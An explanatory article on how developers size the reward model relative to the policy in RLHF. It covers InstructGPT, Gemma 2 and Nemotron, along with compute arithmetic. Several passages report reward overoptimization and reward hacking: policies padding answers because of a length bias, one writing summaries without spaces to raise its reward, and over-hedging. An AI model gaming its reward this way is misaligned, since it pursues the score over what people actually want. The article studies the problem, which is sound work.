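# How large developers make the reward model relative to the policy in RLHF

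## What do the reward model and the policy do, and what is overoptimization?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The policy is the language model being trained, which will eventually answer users. The reward model is a second neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number estimating how much people would like that answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers receive higher numbers.

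The reward model is a converted language model, and developers can choose its size separately from the policy's. They measure size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used a reward model and a policy of the same size. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, although its largest policy had 175 billion parameters. The reward-to-policy ratio, which is the reward model's parameter count divided by the policy's, is 1 in the first paper and about 0.03 for the largest policy in the second.

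### The steps of RLHF

Developers start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The policy starts as this SFT model.

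In the second step, the SFT model, sometimes along with later versions of the policy, produces several answers to each prompt, and hired labelers say which they prefer. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, on 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this is an efficient way to collect comparisons. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy. Most of the answers came from supervised models rather than from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the reward model had little data on the kind of text that reinforcement learning would later produce.

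The third step trains the reward model on these comparisons. The fourth is reinforcement learning, which needs no human labels because the reward model scores the policy's answers. InstructGPT used 31,000 unlabeled prompts for this step. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers, train a new reward model, and repeat the process.

### How a language model becomes a reward model

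A language model's final layer, the unembedding layer, turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network keeps its structure and usually starts with the weights of the SFT model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, takes the number from the special token that marks the end of the answer. The new layer also outputs numbers at earlier tokens, but these are meaningless because training didn't use them.

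Reward models therefore come in the same sizes as the language models they are made from. A developer who wants a larger one needs a larger pretrained model to convert, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) notes that pretraining one for this purpose can be very costly. Removing the output layer also reduces the parameter count. The reduction is slight for large models, but a 14-million-parameter language model in that paper had only 7 million parameters after conversion.

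Training uses the pairs. For each pair the reward model scores both answers, and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen is the score of the answer that people preferred and r_rejected is the score of the other. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, so the sigmoid of the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer the first answer. If the gap is 1, the sigmoid is 0.73, a predicted 73% chance that a labeler picks the higher-scored answer. If the labeler does pick it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If not, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes the scores much more. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever answer the labeler picks.

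The 73% is the reward model's prediction, and it can be wrong. Huang and colleagues plotted the gap against how often the higher-scored answer was the preferred one. Bigger gaps went with higher accuracy, but their reward models were still poorly calibrated.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI's teams shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. For the same reason, a score of 3 from one reward model isn't equivalent to a 3 from another, and researchers who compare reward models of different sizes have to put their scores on a common scale first.

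### The four models in PPO

Most early RLHF pipelines used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO slightly adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The score is not the whole reward. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

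reward = score − β × log(p_policy / p_SFT)

The two probabilities are those that the current policy and the SFT model assign to the answer, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. Huang and colleagues set β to 0.05, so an answer with a score of 3 and a log ratio of 20 gets a reward of 3 − 0.05 × 20 = 2. Stiennon and colleagues said the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

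Computing all this takes up to four models at once.

| Model | Starts as | During PPO | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Training | Writes the answers |
| Reference | SFT model | Frozen, runs forward only | Supplies p_SFT for the penalty |
| Reward model | Product of the comparison step | Frozen, runs forward only | Scores each finished answer |
| Value function | Copy of the reward model | Training | Predicts the final reward from a partial answer |

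The reward model gives one score for a whole answer, so it doesn't show which tokens deserve the credit. The value function estimates, at each token, the reward the finished answer will get, and PPO reinforces choices that turn out better than this estimate. Developers need the value function only during training.

The value function normally begins as a copy of the reward model, so the reward model's size counts twice toward the total number of parameters. With a policy of P parameters and a reward model of R parameters, PPO stores 2P + 2R parameters and trains P + R of them. The total is four times the policy's parameter count if the two models are equal in size, and 2.2 times if the reward model is a tenth as large. Training also takes more memory per parameter than a forward run, because it stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages beside the weights. When Huang and colleagues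 trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy on a machine with eight high-end GPUs, they made room by moving the two frozen models, the reference and the reward model, out of GPU memory.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

Developers want answers that people would judge to be good, but PPO optimizes for the reward model's score. Researchers call this score the proxy reward and check it against a more trusted measure, the gold reward. Overoptimization occurs when further training keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward falls.

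Answer length is a simple example of overoptimization. Suppose the comparison data contain answers of 50 to 200 words, and people usually prefer the longer one because it tends to say more. The reward model learns that longer is better. Reinforcement learning then lengthens the policy's answers, and at first people are pleased. But nothing in the reward model's training shows where extra words stop helping, so the score keeps rising at 400 and 800 words, when readers already find the answers padded. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as their illustration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and mention seeing policies in other experiments give very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training exploits faulty rewards, describes tricks of style, above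 all length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

Stiennon and colleagues measured such a bias. They asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. The same paper includes an early measurement of overoptimization. The team optimized policies against one reward model to varying degrees and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

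In two of the runs by Huang and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter policy learned to write summaries without spaces between words. These runs earned higher reward than the others, even with the penalty included. But GPT-3.5, the outside judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

The gold reward need not come from people. Collecting enough human judgements for these experiments is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Coste and colleagues, who adopted this design, explain that the gold model should be much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and the size gap imitates this. The method gives clean curves, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it omits one source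 of error. Human labelers sometimes pick an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, and an experiment that treats the labels as the truth cannot detect this.

### KL divergence and best-of-n

Saying when a policy becomes overoptimized requires a measure of how much it has been trained. Training steps vary in size, so the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. This is the average of log(p_policy / p_start), the same log ratio as in the penalty above, over answers that the trained policy writes. The divergence is 0 for a policy that hasn't changed. A divergence of 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms) means that the policy's answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start.

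There is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model, with no training at all. In best-of-n sampling the starting model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence has a formula, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in an appendix and later papers took over:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If all the answers the policy might give are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, each has a position u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any position. The best of n draws lands at position u with density n × u^(n−1), so selection makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as probable. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over best-of-n draws, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

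For n = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats but doubles the compute, so the compute that best-of-n needs grows quickly with the number of nats. Drawing 1,000 samples gives 5.9 nats, and the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues drew in their largest run give about 10.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula as an upper bound on the divergence, which is strictly what it is. The derivation assumes that no single answer has much probability to begin with, and this can fail. If a model has just two equally likely answers to a question, the most it can do is always give the better one, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains an example with exactly this limit,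 even though the formula grows without bound. The approximation is much safer for long, open-ended answers, where almost every draw is different.

Divergences in nats are also not comparable across methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward about equally good, yet the PPO policy had moved farther from its starting point. Training can change a policy's wording without affecting the score, and those changes still add to the divergence. Coste and colleagues plotted PPO runs out to 150 nats beside best-of-n runs that ended at 8.4. Within one method, however, the divergence is a sensible way to order runs and to describe where the gold reward peaks.

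### Two intuitions about relative size

Two plausible arguments about the policy's size lead to opposite conclusions. The first is that pairing a large policy with a small reward model is risky. A larger policy can produce a wider range of text, including more of the text that the reward model overrates, and reinforcement learning will push it toward that text. Wang and colleagues make a more general claim, that policies end up in an evaluator's blind spots once they are more capable than the evaluator. Their claim is about capability, though, and parameter count is only a rough measure of that.

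A larger policy may be safer because it writes better answers before reinforcement learning begins. It has less to gain from the reward model, so the developer can stop after fewer nats of KL divergence from the initial policy, before the reward model's flaws matter much. Gao and colleagues briefly tested two policy sizes and did not find that the larger one overoptimized substantially faster, though they remark that one might expect it to.

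Both claims could be true, since the first is about how soon the gold reward starts to fall and the second is about how high it starts. The ratio of reward model size to policy size doesn't distinguish these effects. A developer can halve the ratio by doubling the size of the policy, which affects both, or by halving the size of the reward model, which makes the proxy worse but doesn't change the policy's starting quality.

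## Why did OpenAI use one 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy?

OpenAI chose a small reward model for InstructGPT because reinforcement learning then took much less compute, the small model trained more reliably than a large one, and early tests suggested that the resulting policies were equally good. It used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the ratio of reward model size to policy size ranged from 4.6 for the smallest policy to 0.034 for the largest. In its earlier work on summarization, OpenAI had kept this ratio at 1.

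### Equal sizes in the summarization work

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Each policy, its reward model and its value function were built from the same supervised model, so they were the same size by default. The value function had its own weights, whereas in an earlier project it shared a network with the policy. Sharing saves memory, but updates to a shared value function can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

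In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 65% of comparisons, even after correcting for its longer summaries. But reinforcement learning on this policy took about 320 GPU-days, which the paper listed as a limitation. Training used four networks of that size (the policy, the value function, the reward model and the supervised reference model), with about 27 billion parameters in total. Using four networks the size of the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would require 700 billion.

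The team also ran an overoptimization test with best-of-n sampling. A 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post, a scorer selected the highest-scoring one, and people judged its quality. By the formula in the previous section, 2,048 draws correspond to about 6.6 nats of KL divergence. The scorers were the main 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter reward models, an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with about 75% as much training data, and ROUGE, an automatic metric of word overlap with a human-written summary. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so scorers with different scales can be compared fairly. Summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

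One model wrote all the summaries, so this test varied the reward model's size while holding the policy fixed, at reward-to-policy size ratios of 1 and about 5. But no reward model was smaller than the policy, and Stiennon and colleagues compared the reward models as a group against ROUGE, so their results offer little guidance for a ratio of 0.034.

### The stated reasons

Ouyang and colleagues explain their choice in an appendix. They acknowledge that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, meaning that it could predict unseen human comparisons better. That fits the summarization work, where larger reward models had been more accurate. They chose the 6-billion-parameter model anyway, for the following reasons:

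- Training the 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function.
- A reward model and value function of that size would have greatly increased the compute that PPO needs.
- In early tests, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably at many different learning rates, and the policies trained against them were "equally strong".
- Using the same reward model and value function for every policy made it easier to see what the policy's own size contributed.

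The concern about stability makes sense, because erratic predictions from the value function would lead PPO to reinforce the wrong choices. The Chinese company Baichuan also took care over how the value function starts. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat models in *Baichuan 2* (2023), it trained the value function for 20 steps before it began updating the policy.

The small reward model was easier to work with. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing its learning rate by up to 50% gave similar results, although more than one pass over the data quickly made it overfit the training comparisons and do worse on new ones. They started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on nine public language datasets. They chose that model mostly for historical reasons, and starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results.

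Using the same reward model for every policy size makes the policies easier to compare. If each policy had trained with a reward model of its own size, a better result from the 175-billion-parameter policy could have come from the policy or from its reward model. This benefit to research design doesn't show which reward model is best. A company that only wanted the best product would not have this reason to keep the reward model fixed.

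### The memory arithmetic

PPO stores twice the policy's parameters plus twice the reward model's, as the previous section showed. For the largest InstructGPT policy, that is

175 + 175 + 6 + 6 = 362 billion parameters.

If the reward model and value function each had 175 billion parameters, the total would be 4 × 175 = 700 billion. PPO would train 350 billion of these, compared with 181 billion when the reward model and value function have 6 billion each. The smaller size therefore cuts both the total and the number of trained parameters by almost half. With the smallest policy, however, using 6-billion-parameter models nearly triples the total.

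| Policy | Reward-to-policy ratio | Parameters in memory with the 6B reward model | With a reward model the size of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 4.6 | 14.6B | 5.2B |
| 6B | 1 | 24B | 24B |
| 175B | 0.034 | 362B | 700B |

Trained networks need much more memory per parameter than frozen ones. Ouyang and colleagues stored weights in 16-bit precision with 32-bit master copies and trained with the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for each weight. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. A trained parameter takes about 16: 2 for the working weight, 4 for the master copy, 2 for the gradient and 8 for the running averages, if those are in 32-bit precision. On these assumptions, the InstructGPT arrangement needs about 3.3 terabytes and the equal-sized one about 6.3, before counting activations. Of the 3 terabytes saved, about 2.7 come from the smaller value function and only 0.3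 from the smaller reward model.

Most of the extra memory that a large reward model requires is for the large value function that normally comes with it. A 175-billion-parameter reward model paired with a 6-billion-parameter value function would need about 3.6 terabytes, only a tenth more than InstructGPT's setup. The developer would have to initialize the value function from something other than the large reward model, such as a second, small reward model trained on the same comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues assume that a large reward model comes with a large value function, and their objections about instability and compute apply mainly to the value function.

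The amount of computation is roughly proportional to the parameter count, so a reward model as large as the policy would have almost doubled the computation for PPO. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so doubling the computation for InstructGPT would have brought it to about 3% of that amount. The true increase would have been smaller, because the team mixed ordinary pretraining updates into PPO to preserve the policy's general skills. These updates doubled the training time but involved only the policy.

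The smaller reward model therefore saved little compared with the compute used to train GPT-3, but the saving mattered to a team that needed many runs. Ouyang and colleagues searched a wide range of PPO learning rates for the two smaller policies but tried only two rates for the largest, citing compute constraints.

### How accurate the reward model was

Customers submitted 26,584 of the roughly 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training data, and labelers wrote the rest. The rankings of answers to these prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties. Because each answer appears in several pairs, they contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would. When the team shuffled the pairs and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. It did much better when the team kept all the pairs from one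 prompt together in training.

The team split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four of the groups, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop of about 3 points suggests that most of what the models learned was not specific to particular labelers.

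| Measurement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Reward model agrees with labelers in its training set | 72.4% |
| Reward model agrees with the left-out group of labelers | 69.6% |
| Training labelers agree with one another | 72.6% |
| Separate labelers, who produced no training data, agree with one another | 77.3% |

The reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice would have. A larger model might still have done better. Where labelers disagree, a perfect reward model would always predict the majority choice, so it could match the average labeler more often than labelers match one another.

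A perfect reward model could match a labeler's choice more often than another labeler would, by an amount that depends on how disagreements are spread across pairs. If a share q of labelers prefers the more popular answer in a pair, two random labelers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If all pairs are equally hard, an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that q is about 0.84, so a perfect reward model would be right about 84% of the time. If labelers are instead unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 72.6% of the time, but a perfect reward model would also be right only 72.6% of the time, because it can do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs.

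The real ceiling on the reward model's accuracy lies somewhere between 73% and 84%. In the summarization project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest kind of pair and about 80% on the easiest, so agreement does vary with difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues also found that a majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeler, which suggests some room above the single-labeler rate. The 6-billion-parameter reward model might have been close to the ceiling or 10 points below it.

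### How good the policies were

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the prompt supplied all the necessary information, InstructGPT models invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

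These comparisons combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, and only reinforcement learning trained the policy on the reward model's scores. But labelers also preferred the policies after PPO to models that had gone through SFT alone, so the reward model improved even the largest policy, which was 29 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues had other evidence that the reward model's scores were useful for larger models. They used the scores to choose among versions of their SFT models, because they had found that the scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

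The larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3 models than on the main test prompts. The mismatch between a large policy and a small reward model could cause this drop, but so could the unfamiliar prompts. The pretraining updates are another possible cause, since Ouyang and colleagues report the drop only for policies trained with them.

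The models also hedged too much. Asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came partly from their instructions telling labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The reward model learned to favor hedging, and the policy learned it from the reward model. If they are right, a larger reward model would not have helped, and might have learned the same preference more accurately.

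### The experiment that OpenAI did not publish

Ouyang and colleagues report their comparison of reward model sizes only in the sentence about "equally strong" policies. They don't give the size of the policies in those preliminary experiments, the number of runs, or how they measured strength. They also don't give the validation loss of the 175-billion-parameter reward model or show what its instability looked like. None of their published ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a system at a time, changes the size of the reward model. The ablations cover the strength of the KL penalty, the model from which PPO starts, the learning rate, the batch size, the length of training and the amount of pretraining data.

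To test how reward model size affects overoptimization, an experimenter would train identical policies against a small and a large reward model, ask people to rate each policy's answers at many points in training, and plot a curve for each reward model. Stiennon and colleagues published a curve of human preference against optimization in 2020, but for only one reward model. OpenAI published no such curves for InstructGPT with different reward model sizes.

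A comparison at one stopping point can't replace these curves. Suppose human ratings peak at 10 nats with the small reward model and at 30 with the large one. Policies that both stop at 8 nats could look equally good, and the comparison wouldn't show how much further the large reward model could have improved the policy. OpenAI had good reason to stop early, and it chose InstructGPT's learning rates by human ratings, which would have weeded out badly overoptimized runs. Its claim is credible for the amount of optimization it used, but doesn't show that reward model size is unimportant.

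### Did later recipes copy the small reward model?

At least one prominent open recipe also used a small reward model. In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) presented Microsoft's software for training ChatGPT-like models, which replicates InstructGPT's three steps. They describe the reward model as "usually smaller than the SFT" model. Their examples use the openly available OPT language models and pair a 350-million-parameter reward model with every policy.

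| Policy | Reward-to-policy ratio | Time to train the reward model | Total time for all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.27 | 11 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 13B | 0.027 | 15 minutes | 13.6 hours |
| 66B | 0.005 | 5 minutes | 9 hours |

The hardware ranges from a single GPU for the smallest policy to 64 for the largest, so the times are not comparable between rows. Within each row, reward model training takes a small share of the total time. For the 66-billion-parameter policy, the ratio of reward model size to policy size is about one-sixth of InstructGPT's lowest.

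Yao and colleagues give a practical motive. They wanted researchers without large clusters to be able to run reinforcement learning, and they name keeping several copies of the models in memory as one of its two major burdens. They report speed, price and the largest model that fits on a given machine. They illustrate the quality of the trained models with a sample conversation and don't test other reward model sizes. Their recipe shows that InstructGPT's choice spread, but it adds no evidence that a small reward model is good enough.

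By 2024, OpenAI had moved away from the small reward model in at least one project. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code. They started the policies and reward models for CriticGPT, and for the versions of ChatGPT they compared it with, from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), so policy and reward model must have been about the same size. They don't explain this choice, except to say that they kept their methods close to ChatGPT's. They mention compute limits only when describing the reward model's training data, which included all the critique comparisons and as much ChatGPT data as the compute budget allowed.

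The four-network layout is still in use. *G-Core* (2025), a paper on RLHF training software, lists the same policy, reference, reward model and value function. But making the reward model as large as the policy has become more practical. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample design for training a 70-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model on 72 GPUs. The reward model is frozen, so the design stores it at one byte per parameter, and it takes up only 4 of the GPUs. The design is a teaching exercise, not a record of a real training run. It also has no separate value function, which needed the most computing resources in the equal-sized arrangement that OpenAI rejected in 2022.

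## When do developers use a reward model larger than the policy?

Developers use a larger reward model mainly when the policy is small and they already have a bigger pretrained model they can convert into one. For Gemma 2 in 2024, Google used a reward model about ten times the size of the policy. NVIDIA later trained a 49-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and Alibaba's Qwen team trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with a 72-billion-parameter one. The extra compute is manageable because the reward model scores each finished response in one pass and its weights stay fixed during reinforcement learning.

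### Gemma 2's tenfold reward model

*Gemma 2* (2024) describes Google DeepMind's open-weight language models of roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For RLHF, the Gemma Team used a new reward model that was "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" and more oriented toward conversation, especially over several turns.

| Policy | Total parameters | Ten times the policy | Ratio if one 272B reward model served every policy |
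|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2.6B | 26B | 104 |
| 9B | 9.2B | 92B | 29 |
| 27B | 27.2B | 272B | 10 |

The Gemma Team doesn't state whether it trained one reward model for all the policies or a separate one for each. Separate reward models fit the phrase "an order of magnitude" best, since a single 272-billion-parameter reward model would be two orders of magnitude larger than the smallest policy. A single 92-billion-parameter one would be 35 times as large as the smallest policy but only 3.4 times as large as the largest. The figures of 92 and 272 billion are estimates, because people might use "an order of magnitude" for a factor of 6 or of 15.

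The Gemma 2 team could have built the reward model for the 2B policy from the 27B Gemma 2 model. A reward model ten times the size of the 9B or 27B policy had to start from a model outside the Gemma 2 family, which the team doesn't name.

The team gives no reason for the size either, but it also used larger models at other stages. It pretrained the 2B and 9B models to match a larger model's next-token predictions, a method called knowledge distillation, and used a larger model to write most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. A large reward model is another way to pass a big model's knowledge to a small one, since it can recognize good answers that the policy cannot yet write reliably.

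The published results don't show how much the reward model helped. The paper's ablations cover distillation, attention design, depth and prompt formatting, but not reward model size. The 9B model scored 1187 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers, level with an early version of GPT-4 at 1186. But the team had also changed the pretraining and added post-training data since the first Gemma models, so the score doesn't isolate the reward model's effect.

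### The other Gemma models

The first Gemma models had nominal sizes of 2 and 7 billion parameters. *Gemma* (2024) describes training a reward model on pairs of answers that human raters had compared, but doesn't give the reward model's size. The Gemma team also had a "high capacity model" compare the policy's responses with a baseline model's, and used the results to choose training settings and reduce reward hacking. This large model checked the policies from outside the training loop, much as a gold reward checks a proxy. In Gemma 2, a large model supplied the reward itself.

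Later Gemma papers don't give the reward model's size, so Google may have kept the tenfold ratio or dropped it. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists reward models trained on human feedback, rewards from running code, and rewards for matching the known answer to a math problem. The team averaged the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers models of 2.3 to 31 billion parameters and describes their post-training as similar to Gemma 3's.

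### What a large reward model costs

A forward pass through a network takes roughly 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Training on a token takes about three times as many, because it adds a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. Suppose a 27-billion-parameter policy writes a 1,000-token response, and the developer uses no value function.

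| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Policy writes the response | 5.4 × 10^13 |
| Reference model reads it | 5.4 × 10^13 |
| Policy trains on it | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Subtotal without the reward model | 2.7 × 10^14 |
| 270B reward model reads it | 5.4 × 10^14 |
| Total with the 270B reward model | 8.1 × 10^14 |

A 27-billion-parameter reward model would need only 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, for a total of about 3.2 × 10^14. Making the reward model ten times larger therefore multiplies the compute per response by about 2.5. In general, the compute is proportional to 5 + r, where r is the reward-to-policy size ratio. The 5 counts the passes outside the reward model: one to generate the response, one for the reference model and the equivalent of three to train the policy. Prompt tokens add to every step in the same proportion, so they don't change the comparison.

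When the policy is small, a large reward model greatly increases the compute per response in relative terms but not in absolute terms. If Google used a single 272-billion-parameter reward model for the 2B Gemma policy, each response would have taken 18 times as much compute as with a reward model the same size as the policy. That is about 5.7 × 10^14 FLOP, which is less than a response from the 27B policy would have taken with the same reward model.

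The FLOP count probably overstates the delay from a larger reward model. A policy has to run the whole network for each token it generates, which uses a GPU inefficiently, whereas a reward model processes all the tokens of a finished response together. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that when NVIDIA trained a 253-billion-parameter policy, generating responses took more of each training step's time than anything else, although generation is only a fifth of the policy's FLOP in the arithmetic above.

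Memory doesn't rule out a large reward model either. NVIDIA designed the 340-billion-parameter models in *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) to fit on a single server with eight GPUs at one byte per parameter.

A value function as large as the reward model would add as much compute as four more forward passes of the reward model, because it would read each response to predict the reward and then train on it. With 270 billion parameters in each of the two models, the total rises to about 3.0 × 10^15 FLOP, 5.5 times the total with 27 billion parameters in each.

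Several newer recipes do without a value function. The first Gemma models used a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm older than PPO that makes responses more likely according to their reward. Gemma 2's method was similar to that of an updated first-generation Gemma, so it may not have needed a value function either. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used REINFORCE with four sampled responses per prompt and compared each response's score with the average of the other three. If the scores are 2, 3, 3 and 4, the best response beats that average by 1.33 and becomes more likely, while the worst trails it by 1.33 and becomes less likely. The average replaces the value function, so no extra network is needed. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular successor to PPO, also compares each response with others to the same prompt.

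The argument is weaker for mixture-of-experts policies, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One Gemma 4 model has 26 billion parameters but uses 3.8 billion at a time. If its developers had scored it with a 270-billion-parameter reward model that uses all its parameters for each token, the reward model would have about 10 times as many parameters as the policy has in total and 71 times as many as the policy uses at a time, and it would do about 93% of the computation.

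These calculations leave out the compute used to pretrain the large model. Converting it into a reward model takes little compute by comparison. NVIDIA pretrained its 340-billion-parameter base model on 9 trillion tokens, then trained the reward model on about 10,000 human-annotated examples. If those examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass over them took about a millionth of the pretraining compute.

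### Scoring the policy and scoring data

Developers also use reward models outside reinforcement learning. They may use one to choose which existing responses to train on or to label which of two responses is better, or they may publish it for others to use. The ratio of reward model size to policy size is directly relevant to overoptimization during training only in what researchers call online use, when the reward model scores the policy's own responses as the policy learns.

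A policy trained online against a reward model can move, over many rounds, toward responses the reward model overrates. In one set of runs in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model, and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, was the first to peak and decline.

A reward model's errors also affect the data it selects, but selection can exploit those errors only to a limited extent. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a distribution with a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats from the model that wrote them, and that model doesn't learn to write responses that score higher. The policy that later trains on the selected responses inherits any mistakes in them, and those mistakes are the same whether the policy has 8 billion or 253 billion parameters. Selection becomes more like training directly against the reward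 model if a developer repeatedly trains the policy, has it write new responses and selects from those, since each round gives the policy another chance to exploit the reward model.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron reward models

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is much larger than most published reward models, but it is the same size as the policy it helped to train, because NVIDIA made both from the same 340-billion-parameter base model. It scores each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the reward. NVIDIA trained it to predict such ratings using its HelpSteer2 dataset, and reported that this separates helpfulness from length better than training it to predict which of two responses people preferred.

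The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes NVIDIA using its reward model only to prepare and analyze data. The reward model filtered out low-scoring synthetic conversations before supervised fine-tuning. It also ranked responses from several models to make pairs for preference training, except where a known answer or a program could decide which was correct. NVIDIA had first asked a general language model to pick the better response, but switched because the reward model was much more accurate on pairs that were hard to tell apart. NVIDIA also used the reward model to compare the difficulty of two sets of prompts, by scoring a much smaller Mistral model's answers to each. NVIDIA didn't train the Mistral model on these scores, so the size gap couldn't cause overoptimization.

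NVIDIA trained the policy on these pairs with two algorithms. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other without using a reward model during training. NVIDIA found that the policy overfitted when DPO ran for long, and that gains on one benchmark often came with losses on others. DPO uses only which response was preferred, so it keeps widening the gap in likelihood even when the other response was nearly as good.

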